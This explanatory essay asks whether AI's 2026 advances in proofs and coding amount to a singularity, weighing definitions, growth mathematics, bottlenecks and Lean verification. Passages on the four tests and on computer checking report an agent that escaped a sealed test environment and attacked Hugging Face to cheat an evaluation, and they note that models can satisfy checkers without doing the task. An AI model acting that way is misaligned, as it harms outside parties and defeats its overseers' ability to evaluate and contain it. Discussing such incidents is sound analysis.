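# Whether AI's rapid progress in coding and mathematics amounts to a singularity, and how far it carries over to medicine and the physical world

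## What "singularity" has meant and what each meaning requires

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that past experience no longer predicts what follows. Mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and in most versions the cause is an artificial intelligence (AI) that can build a better AI. For decades it was a forecast, but in 2026, after AI systems proved famous open conjectures and took over much of the programming at the companies that make them, several leaders of those companies began to describe it as already under way. They do not all mean the same thing by the word, so there can be strong evidence for one meaning and none for another.

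### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists, bankers and policymakers at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok that the singularity "has now begun". The text of his lecture, published in the newsletter *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), describes the singularity as a time when AI drastically speeds up science and technology and people find it hard to keep up. He argues that for half a century most countries have hired more and more researchers and got less out of each one, and that AI able to do part of the research would change that. Clark thinks this is already happening in software, since Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He also sees first signs elsewhere: AI has supplied core insights for old mathematical problems,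 helped researchers to design viruses from scratch, and begun to run laboratory equipment remotely. He predicted that "these capabilities will not stop at coding" and that science and robotics would go the same way. Most of the lecture's argument depends on this claim about transfer, the extent to which a gain in one field brings gains in another.

Seven weeks later Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, said on a podcast that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026). But in July he had said "We are now, like, in the singularity", a remark that Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) reports alongside a similar one from Elon Musk. The inconsistency suggests that Altman had no sharp line in mind. Other industry leaders choose their words more carefully. Axios' *AI's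 architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", while Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential".

All of these people have money or standing at stake in the answer. Forbes put Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026, according to 字母榜's profile *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). When he spoke, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a reported valuation of about $1.5 trillion (财联社, *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控*, 2026). Clark openly calls himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it. Altman also sells the technology, but in the December interview he asked for limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. Such limits would bind both OpenAI and its competitors.

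The people who deny the claim also have stakes in it, though smaller ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, has a public bet on what AI will fail to do. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he answered Altman's July remark and complained that none of the executives had defined the word. Two academics, Riemer and Peter (2026), also replied to Altman in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Their article ends with a call for "most of all, education", and the University of Sydney reprinted it on a site that offers companies custom courses. Two days after Clark's lecture, the economist John Quiggin (2026) reissued his sceptical 2005 book review in *The Singularity has been postponed*. He was prompted by a debate among economists rather than by Clark, and he would naturally like his old judgment to hold up. These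 stakes don't settle who is right, but they are a reason to rely on measurements, which require a definition of the word.

### From von Neumann to Chalmers

The word "singularity" entered this subject through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. They sensed that history was heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam does not mention intelligent machines in that sentence. As mathematicians, both men would have known the term from complex analysis, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so that nobody can extrapolate from the nearby values to the point itself.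 Ulam also records that von Neumann thought a calamity soon after the Second World War extremely likely, and that it did not come.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the passage that Marcus quotes, Good adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity before the explosion begins. But in 2026 the companies are trying to start this process with systems that are very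 good at programming and mathematics and much weaker at some other things.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge joined the two ideas. Vinge's own list of his essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed attempt to a magazine column of January 1983, but the version people cite is a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Its abstract predicts the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and soon afterwards the end of the human era. The cause of the change, Vinge wrote, would be technology that creates entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and science might get there by several routes. Clark's lecture borrows another line of Vinge's, that at the singularity people will have to throw out their old models of the world, and "a new reality rules". Thirty years from 1993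 was 2023. Vinge also gave a wider window, 2005 to 2030, which is still open, and in 2007 he gave a talk titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, but he also changed its meaning. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he predicts an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and a billionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045 as people merge with machines. Kurzweil bases these predictions on extending trends, above all Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that this method fits badly with the older versions of the idea. Good expected a sudden upward break in the trend, and Vinge thought nobody could forecast past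 the singularity, whereas Kurzweil extends the same trend through it and predicts dates for what comes after.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's argument into numbered premises. In his version, there will be human-level AI, and AI somewhat above that level will follow because people can extend the method that produced human-level AI. Repeating that step often enough will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. The argument depends on the premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain leads to a smaller one, the series flattens out. Chalmers also allowed for "defeaters", such as disasters, a decision not to go on, or a lack of resources, any of which could stop the sequence even if the logic is sound.

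David Thorstad, a philosopher who thinks the argument fails, opens *Against the singularity hypothesis* with a useful standard from earlier literature. Anyone who asserts a singularity should name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that the acceleration will cause a break in human history. "We are in the singularity" is incomplete by that standard. Good's quantity is machine intelligence and Clark's is the pace of science, but Altman's is hard to identify.

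### Four tests

Four separate claims have travelled under the one word, and each can serve as a test.

1. *Self-acceleration.* AI does so much of the work of building better AI that AI progress speeds itself up.
2. *Superiority.* AI outperforms people in nearly all fields.
3. *Unpredictability.* Change comes so fast, or is so strange, that people can no longer follow or predict it.
4. *Rising growth.* The growth rate of the economy keeps going up.

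The self-acceleration test comes from Good and is the one the companies care about most, though they call it recursive self-improvement. By August 2026, Axios reported, the industry had not fully achieved it, because people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. If AI agents designed, ran and checked the training of a successor, and the successor did the same job faster, that would be a loop even if no single model ever edited itself. Riemer and Peter therefore use the wrong test when they deny that self-improvement has happened at all. They correctly point out that a language model's internal parameters are fixed after training, and that the model that broke into another company's systems in July was the same model afterwards. The loop's strength is the better test, and Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates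 that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Good's standard for superiority, "any man however clever", is very high. Marcus applies a version of it with ten tasks from his bet, each of which an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. After Altman's July remark, he counted at most two that current systems could do. Riemer and Peter object to the whole comparison, writing that people and machines are not progressing along a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Their objection rules out a single score for "intelligence", but it is much weaker against counting the fields in which AI surpasses people, because proofs, programs, diagnoses and laundry folding can each be judged separately.

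Unpredictability is the oldest of the four meanings and the hardest to define. Altman appealed to it in the December interview, where he said that history is no longer a reliable guide, according to APPSO's Chinese account, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026). Yet the limits he proposed there were meant to ensure that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future", which implies that people still can. Unpredictability is also a matter of degree. One contributor to an online debate about Vinge's essay, preserved in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, suggested that people might foresee some of what a superhuman mind does, as ants may foresee some of what people do.

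Some writers make loss of control part of this test, but it is better to keep prediction and control separate. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, did not count this as a singularity, because the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Marcus says much the same. Both are right that the models could be shut down, but that does not make them predictable. An exchange can halt trading whenever it likes, yet nobody can predict share prices. People could lose the ability to predict AI well before they lose the power to stop it, or the other way round.

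Economists have mostly studied the singularity as rising economic growth, and William Nordhaus has proposed ways to look for it in economic statistics. Clark cited Anthropic's projection that the American economy will reach about $44 trillion in 2030, up from a little over $30 trillion now. *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (新智元, 2026) explains that this is the most extreme of the model's three scenarios. With ordinary growth of about 2% a year, the economy would reach $33.5 trillion. The "modest" scenario adds 1.6% to that, "substantial" adds 8.3%, and "extreme" adds 32.4%, with annual growth reaching 15.4% by about 2030. The $44 trillion figure is not evidence of a singularity because it assumes one, in which AI takes over complex research and improves itself.

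Passing one test does not guarantee passing the next. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three beliefs that people in the field tend to hold together: imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation of the world. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the link between the first two, arguing that AI could automate all of AI research and still not become superior in every domain. Altman himself questions the link to economic growth. He told his interviewers that AI will be so deflationary that "GDP may go down" while people live far better. If so, GDP could fail to register the largest rise in living standards on record, and failing the growth test would be weaker evidence against a singularity than it seems.

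### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, often because it goes to infinity there. Fast growth alone does not produce one. Suppose a quantity A, such as the output of an economy or the capability of AI, grows continuously at 10% a year, so that dA/dt = 0.1A. This is exponential growth. A doubles every 6.9 years and eventually becomes enormous, but it has a finite value at every future date, so there is no singularity. Taken literally, Amodei's "AI exponential" implies that there will not be one.

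The growth rate could instead rise with A, as it would if better AI sped up AI progress. The simplest case is dA/dt = 0.1A². Starting from A = 1, growth is again 10% a year, but it is 20% when A reaches 2 and 40% when A reaches 4. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years. The solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which is undefined at t = 10. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

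| Year | Exponential, dA/dt = 0.1A | Hyperbolic, dA/dt = 0.1A² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no value |

No real quantity becomes infinite. Chips, energy or something else would run short first, so the equation would stop describing the world some time before year 10. The pattern of shortening doublings is the part of the mathematics that still applies, and self-acceleration and rising growth would produce the same pattern in data.

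The growth pattern depends on b in the equation dA/dt = 0.1A^(1+b), where b measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. If b is above zero, A becomes infinite after 10/b years. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last, which is the case Chalmers had to exclude with his premise about proportion. With b = −0.5, for example, the first three doublings take 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years. A jump in growth from 2% to 15% a year would transform an economy, but if the rate then stayed at 15%, growth would still be exponential.

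Small values of b are hard to detect. With b = 0.1, A takes a hundred years to reach infinity. After the first ten years it stands at 2.87, against 2.72 for the plain exponential, and its growth rate has risen from 10% to 11.1%. No benchmark or national account is precise enough to establish much from that difference. If the loop is weak, the same ten years of data could therefore be consistent with both the claim that there is no sign of acceleration and the claim that it has begun.

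### Tasks that a computer can check

AI's gains in 2026 were largest in tasks that are both software-bound and verifiable. A task is software-bound if people or machines can do and check it entirely on a computer, as with writing a program or proving a theorem. It is verifiable if a machine can check the result quickly, cheaply and automatically. Many tasks are both, but writing a novel is only software-bound, because no program can check whether the novel is good.

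The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how far automatic checking can go. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. No person could have read it in that time. Five days after the release, a physicist posted an 83-page theory of quantum gravity developed with an OpenAI model. That work was also software-bound in a sense, but no equivalent of Lean can check whether a theory describes nature, and physicists are still arguing about this one.

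Quick checking helps in two ways, the first of which is in training. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The cycle then repeats on new problems. A hundred attempts at each of ten thousand problems require a million verdicts. If each verdict takes one second, a thousand computers can deliver them all in about 17 minutes. By contrast, the trial of rentosertib, a lung disease treatment found with AI, involves 320 patients over 52 weeks and produces one verdict.

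Checking also helps after training. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem only once in a hundred tries. If it tries 300 times and the tries are independent, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. With an automatic checker, finding a correct answer among the 300 takes almost no effort, so an unreliable model becomes a reliable system. Without one, somebody has to read 300 answers, about 297 of which are wrong, and many of the wrong ones look plausible.

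The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), generalizes the pattern. He argues that wherever people can check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. Competitive programming and well-defined mathematical problems fit this description. Patel also includes AI research, which is more debatable because testing a research idea may take a long and expensive run on scarce chips. A known weakness of this kind of training is that it rewards whatever satisfies the checker, and a model can sometimes do that without doing the task. The attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to do this.

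### The bottleneck rule

In his review of Kurzweil's book, Quiggin argued in 2005 that people whose lives centre on computers feel that everything is accelerating, while change outside that narrow sector had become very slow. His copy of the book took six weeks to reach him in Australia from its American publisher, about as long as a steamship would have needed to bring one to his great-grandfather, though he could download shelves of other books in minutes.

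Amdahl's law, named after an engineer who applied it to processors in the 1960s, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If a share s of the process is sped up k times, the whole speeds up by 1/((1 − s) + s/k), and never by more than 1/(1 − s). Suppose a project takes ten months, four at a computer and six in a laboratory. If AI makes the computer work a hundred times faster, those four months shrink to little more than a day, but the project still takes just over six months. The overall speedup is 1/(0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.66, and infinitely fast computers would raise it only to 1.67.

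Suppose, for illustration, that writing code took half of a researcher's time, and that Clark's tenfold increase in code meant writing it ten times faster. Research would then go 1.8 times faster. The slow steps differ for whole economies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) discusses the lecture alongside an IMF staff note, which forecasts that infrastructure and adoption will shape the gains. Even Altman, who expects great progress in biology next, conceded in December that experts disagree widely about how much AI can help where experiments are slow and data are scarce.

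The rule gives sceptics only limited support, because most of the gain comes from speeding up the last few percent of a process. Making 90% of a process a hundred times faster makes the whole 9 times faster, while doing the same to 99% makes it 50 times faster. A field can therefore seem to change little for years while AI takes over step after step, then change abruptly when AI speeds up the last slow step.

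The formula also assumes that every step in a fixed list must still happen, but good predictions can remove some steps. If AI picked better candidates and so halved the laboratory work in the ten-month project, from six months to three, the project could go up to 3.3 times faster, twice the maximum speedup from faster computer work alone. In medicine and robotics, the useful measure is therefore how many patients, experiments or hours on the road a result still needs.

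## Mathematics in 2026

Pure mathematics is software-bound and much of it is now verifiable, so if AI speeds up any science, it should speed up this one first. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by 2025 could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Between May and November 2026, they settled all or part of seven famous research problems.

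### Seven problems in seven months

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

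By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of space to another point. It says that if such a map never flattens space (its "Jacobian determinant" is never zero), a second polynomial map can undo it. Checking a counterexample involves calculating a determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called the Fable counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

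On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI result on one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with the speed becoming infinite after a finite time. Such a blowup would be a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. OpenAI said that blowup can happen, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Its model took 88 hours, according to Patel. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the computing cost at $15 million or more and the length of the solution at 166 pages.

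People contributed a lot to this result. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted progress he had made with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). The two sides still disagree about what happened. Both sides used an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. As Tao (2026) explained in a post that day, the approach is to keep adding small, rapid ripples to a flow. The larger motion amplifies each ripple until the ripple takes over, just in time for the next one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, proved the harder version, in which no outside force acts.

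Two more results came out on 26 October. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method could do fundamentally better, because the exponent must grow in proportion to n. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and stated that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. The new exponent grows more slowly than n but can still be very large. If it were the square root of n, ten thousand switches would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, therefore remains open.

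OpenAI's other October result concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, until OpenAI produced a computer-checked one. Proving this is half of a Millennium problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", is still open. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof built on.

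The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that the classes VP and VNP differ, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. VP contains the families of polynomials that a computer can evaluate with reasonably few additions and multiplications, such as the determinant of a grid of numbers. VNP contains all of these and others, including the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. The result means that a computer cannot evaluate the permanent with similarly few additions and multiplications.

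### What a proof checker does

From September on, each of these results came with a computer-checked proof, usually in Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number a is even if a = m + m for some whole number m. Given a = m + m and b = n + n, a proof has to produce a whole number r such that a + b = r + r. The proof can use r = m + n and cite previously proved rules of addition to show that the two sides are equal. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against a fixed list of logical rules. The kernel would reject the proof if it used r = m + n + 1 instead. The check doesn't depend on why m + n was chosen, so it works just as well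 on a proof that nobody understands.

Proofs in Lean can cite earlier theorems, and most rely on Mathlib, a large library that human experts have vetted. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that can stand in for any missing part of a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) uses it to "prove" that 2 = 2, but it would work just as well for 2 = 3, so anyone judging a finished proof has to check that no "sorry" remains.

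Translating mathematics into Lean used to be very slow. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he expected to take a community several years. Anthropic reported this year that Claude did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to run the code, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores.

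Buzzard described that episode in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to how much assurance the phrase in its title gives. His main warning is that Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, not whether that statement is the one they meant. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake is harmless because no proof of the statement will ever pass, but accidentally writing a statement that is too easy is worse, because its proof will pass.

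In early October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but readers can easily assume that a theorem with Lean code has been checked. Even a complete formal statement can be hard to judge. One company's formal classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic acknowledges in its paper on VP versus VNP that only AI readers had compared the formal statements with the informal ones.

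A published paper and its Lean code can also contain different arguments. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found this in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The theorem stands because Lean checked a proof of it, but that proof is not the one in the 166-page paper.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. Its well-understood zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that all the others lie on the line in the complex plane with real part ½. This matters because the zeros control how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. For primes below a million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 130. The hypothesis implies that the error at that point cannot exceed about 550, and it sets a similar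 limit for numbers far too large for anyone to count up to.

Alpöge, a number theorist, had wanted to solve the problem since his student days. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes his account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. VentureBeat reports that the work took about six weeks, while Quanta Magazine, in Torres's summary, describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. Either way, the process was very different from the one behind OpenAI's October release, most of which came from single prompts.

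*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into one very hard part and two fairly standard ones. The hard part uses advanced number theory to set an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, and shows that the limit holds across long stretches of numbers, however far out one looks. A zero to the right of the line would make those sums exceed the limit, so no such zero exists. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry about the line, which rules out zeros on the left as well. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including whole established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean.

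Alpöge published the 17 million lines without a paper. They were split across 175,187 files, only one of which contained a comment. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how volunteers answered four questions that Buzzard had posed the week before, and so established within a day that the proof is correct.

1. *Is the formal statement right?* It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement sixteen months earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to fit the proof.
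2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. *Does it prove that statement and not a lookalike?* Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

The last point protects against a bug in any one kernel, and Lean's kernel had contained one. Two of the other checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these two needed only 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

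Volunteers then tried to shrink the code by deleting whatever the final theorem did not use, but this removed only about 8%. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines, which an ordinary computer can build in an hour or two. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted it the next day.

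Jay estimated that 76,000 lines would make fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. But the estimate relied on Alpöge's statement that a written version of the original ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge later admitted was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000. By Jay's method, that makes about 310 pages, which is probably too few because the compact code packs more into each line. A proof of several hundred pages would be long and hard, but mathematicians have read such proofs before.

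### Ord's objection and Patel's reply

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that proving theorems is only one part of mathematics. In *Mathematics Is More Than Proof*, he writes that AI systems are starting to automate that part, but "there is currently very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up profound new fields. Patel replies that the same facts can be read the opposite way, since AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do those things. A week after Patel wrote this, the Riemann proof provided a second, much more famous example.

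The two positions are compatible, and Patel concedes most of Ord's. He agrees that AI has done best where checking is easiest, as in the search for counterexamples, and that inventing group theory mattered far more than knowing how many pairs of dots can sit one unit apart. His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the missing abilities will stop AI from solving hard problems. But people had already done the work that requires those abilities, by choosing the seven problems, some more than a century ago, and building much of the theory that the solutions use. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. AI may still have a large stock of such theory to exploit. No one knows how far it could get after using up that stock, and the seven results offer little evidence, though the 3-SAT algorithm comes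 closest. Patel also argues that AI research depends less on new theory than mathematics does, which is part of his case for expecting superintelligence by 2030.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows what AI can do with a perfect way to check its answers but no new idea. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its fractional solutions can be combined to make new ones, and the rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and they did not settle whether ranks have an upper limit. But they were much faster than earlier efforts, which took from 2006, when Elkies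 reached 28, until 2024 to reach 29.

Five days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) worried that AI could do harm by solving a problem in the wrong way. Mathematicians value a great problem largely for the methods they invent while working on it, and a solution produced mostly by AI might keep the problem from leading to further advances. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that mathematicians should give academic credit for a "motivated explanation" of a result, as they always have for a new proof. That would reward work that AI has left undone, though AI may eventually become as good at explaining results as it is at proving them.

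### Mathematics and the four tests

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thinks the argument about definitions has become an excuse. He recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when an AI solved a Millennium problem. Now that it has happened, people say that of course AI can do that, and name a different milestone. He thinks the news of September 2026 would obviously have looked like the beginning of a singularity to people in 2006. He concludes that the singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed, since he still unloads his own dishwasher.

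He is right that critics should not invent a new condition every time AI meets the old one. But a warning sign of a singularity is different from the singularity itself. In 2006 it was natural to assume that a machine able to solve a Millennium problem could also do most other intellectual work. The abilities of 2026 systems are more uneven, so the sign has appeared without all the other abilities people expected to accompany it.

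AI now outdoes nearly all mathematicians at proving theorems that someone has already stated, but the superiority test requires it to do the same in nearly all fields. Buckmaster called September "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses the comparison and asks whether mathematics is about to be "solved". An expert still guided the Riemann proof, however, which was the greatest of the seven.

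These results are weak evidence of self-acceleration, since a theorem about primes does not make the next model cheaper to train. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that the methods behind the proof should work on anything that can be tested, including building better AI. Evidence for that claim has to come from AI research. The theorems do even less for economic growth. Tao points out that engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work, so a Navier–Stokes proof will change little for them.

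The evidence is strongest for unpredictability. In August an unreleased Claude model raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than a week before. Anthropic's remark covered only those techniques, so it was not exactly a failed forecast. But Yudkowsky notes that a week before the hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035, nine years too late.

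How well people can follow the new results varies. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. On 20 November Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. A proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was readable. The new Navier–Stokes proof was readable in principle but needed more work, and the Riemann proof existed only as code. Two days later Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three AI systems, but it still leaves the hard part as thirteen unproved assumptions. Understanding a proof took days in one case and may take years in another. AI is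 also helping people understand the proofs, so it is too early to say that mathematicians have permanently lost the ability to follow them.

The volume of papers may be a bigger problem than the difficulty of any one proof. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explained that it changed its rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, every submission is public and names its authors, and one author must explain the work on video. The two previous conferences had drawn about 800 submissions, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 despite the stricter rules.

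## Coding and AI research inside the leading labs

The self-acceleration test depends on what happens inside the few companies that build the leading models. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose what to reveal. But in autumn 2026 outside evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

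### How long a task AI can finish

The usual measure of AI's ability in software comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out how long a task can be before the model fails half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Jack Clark co-wrote in June 2026, reports that by this measure Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take people four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks.

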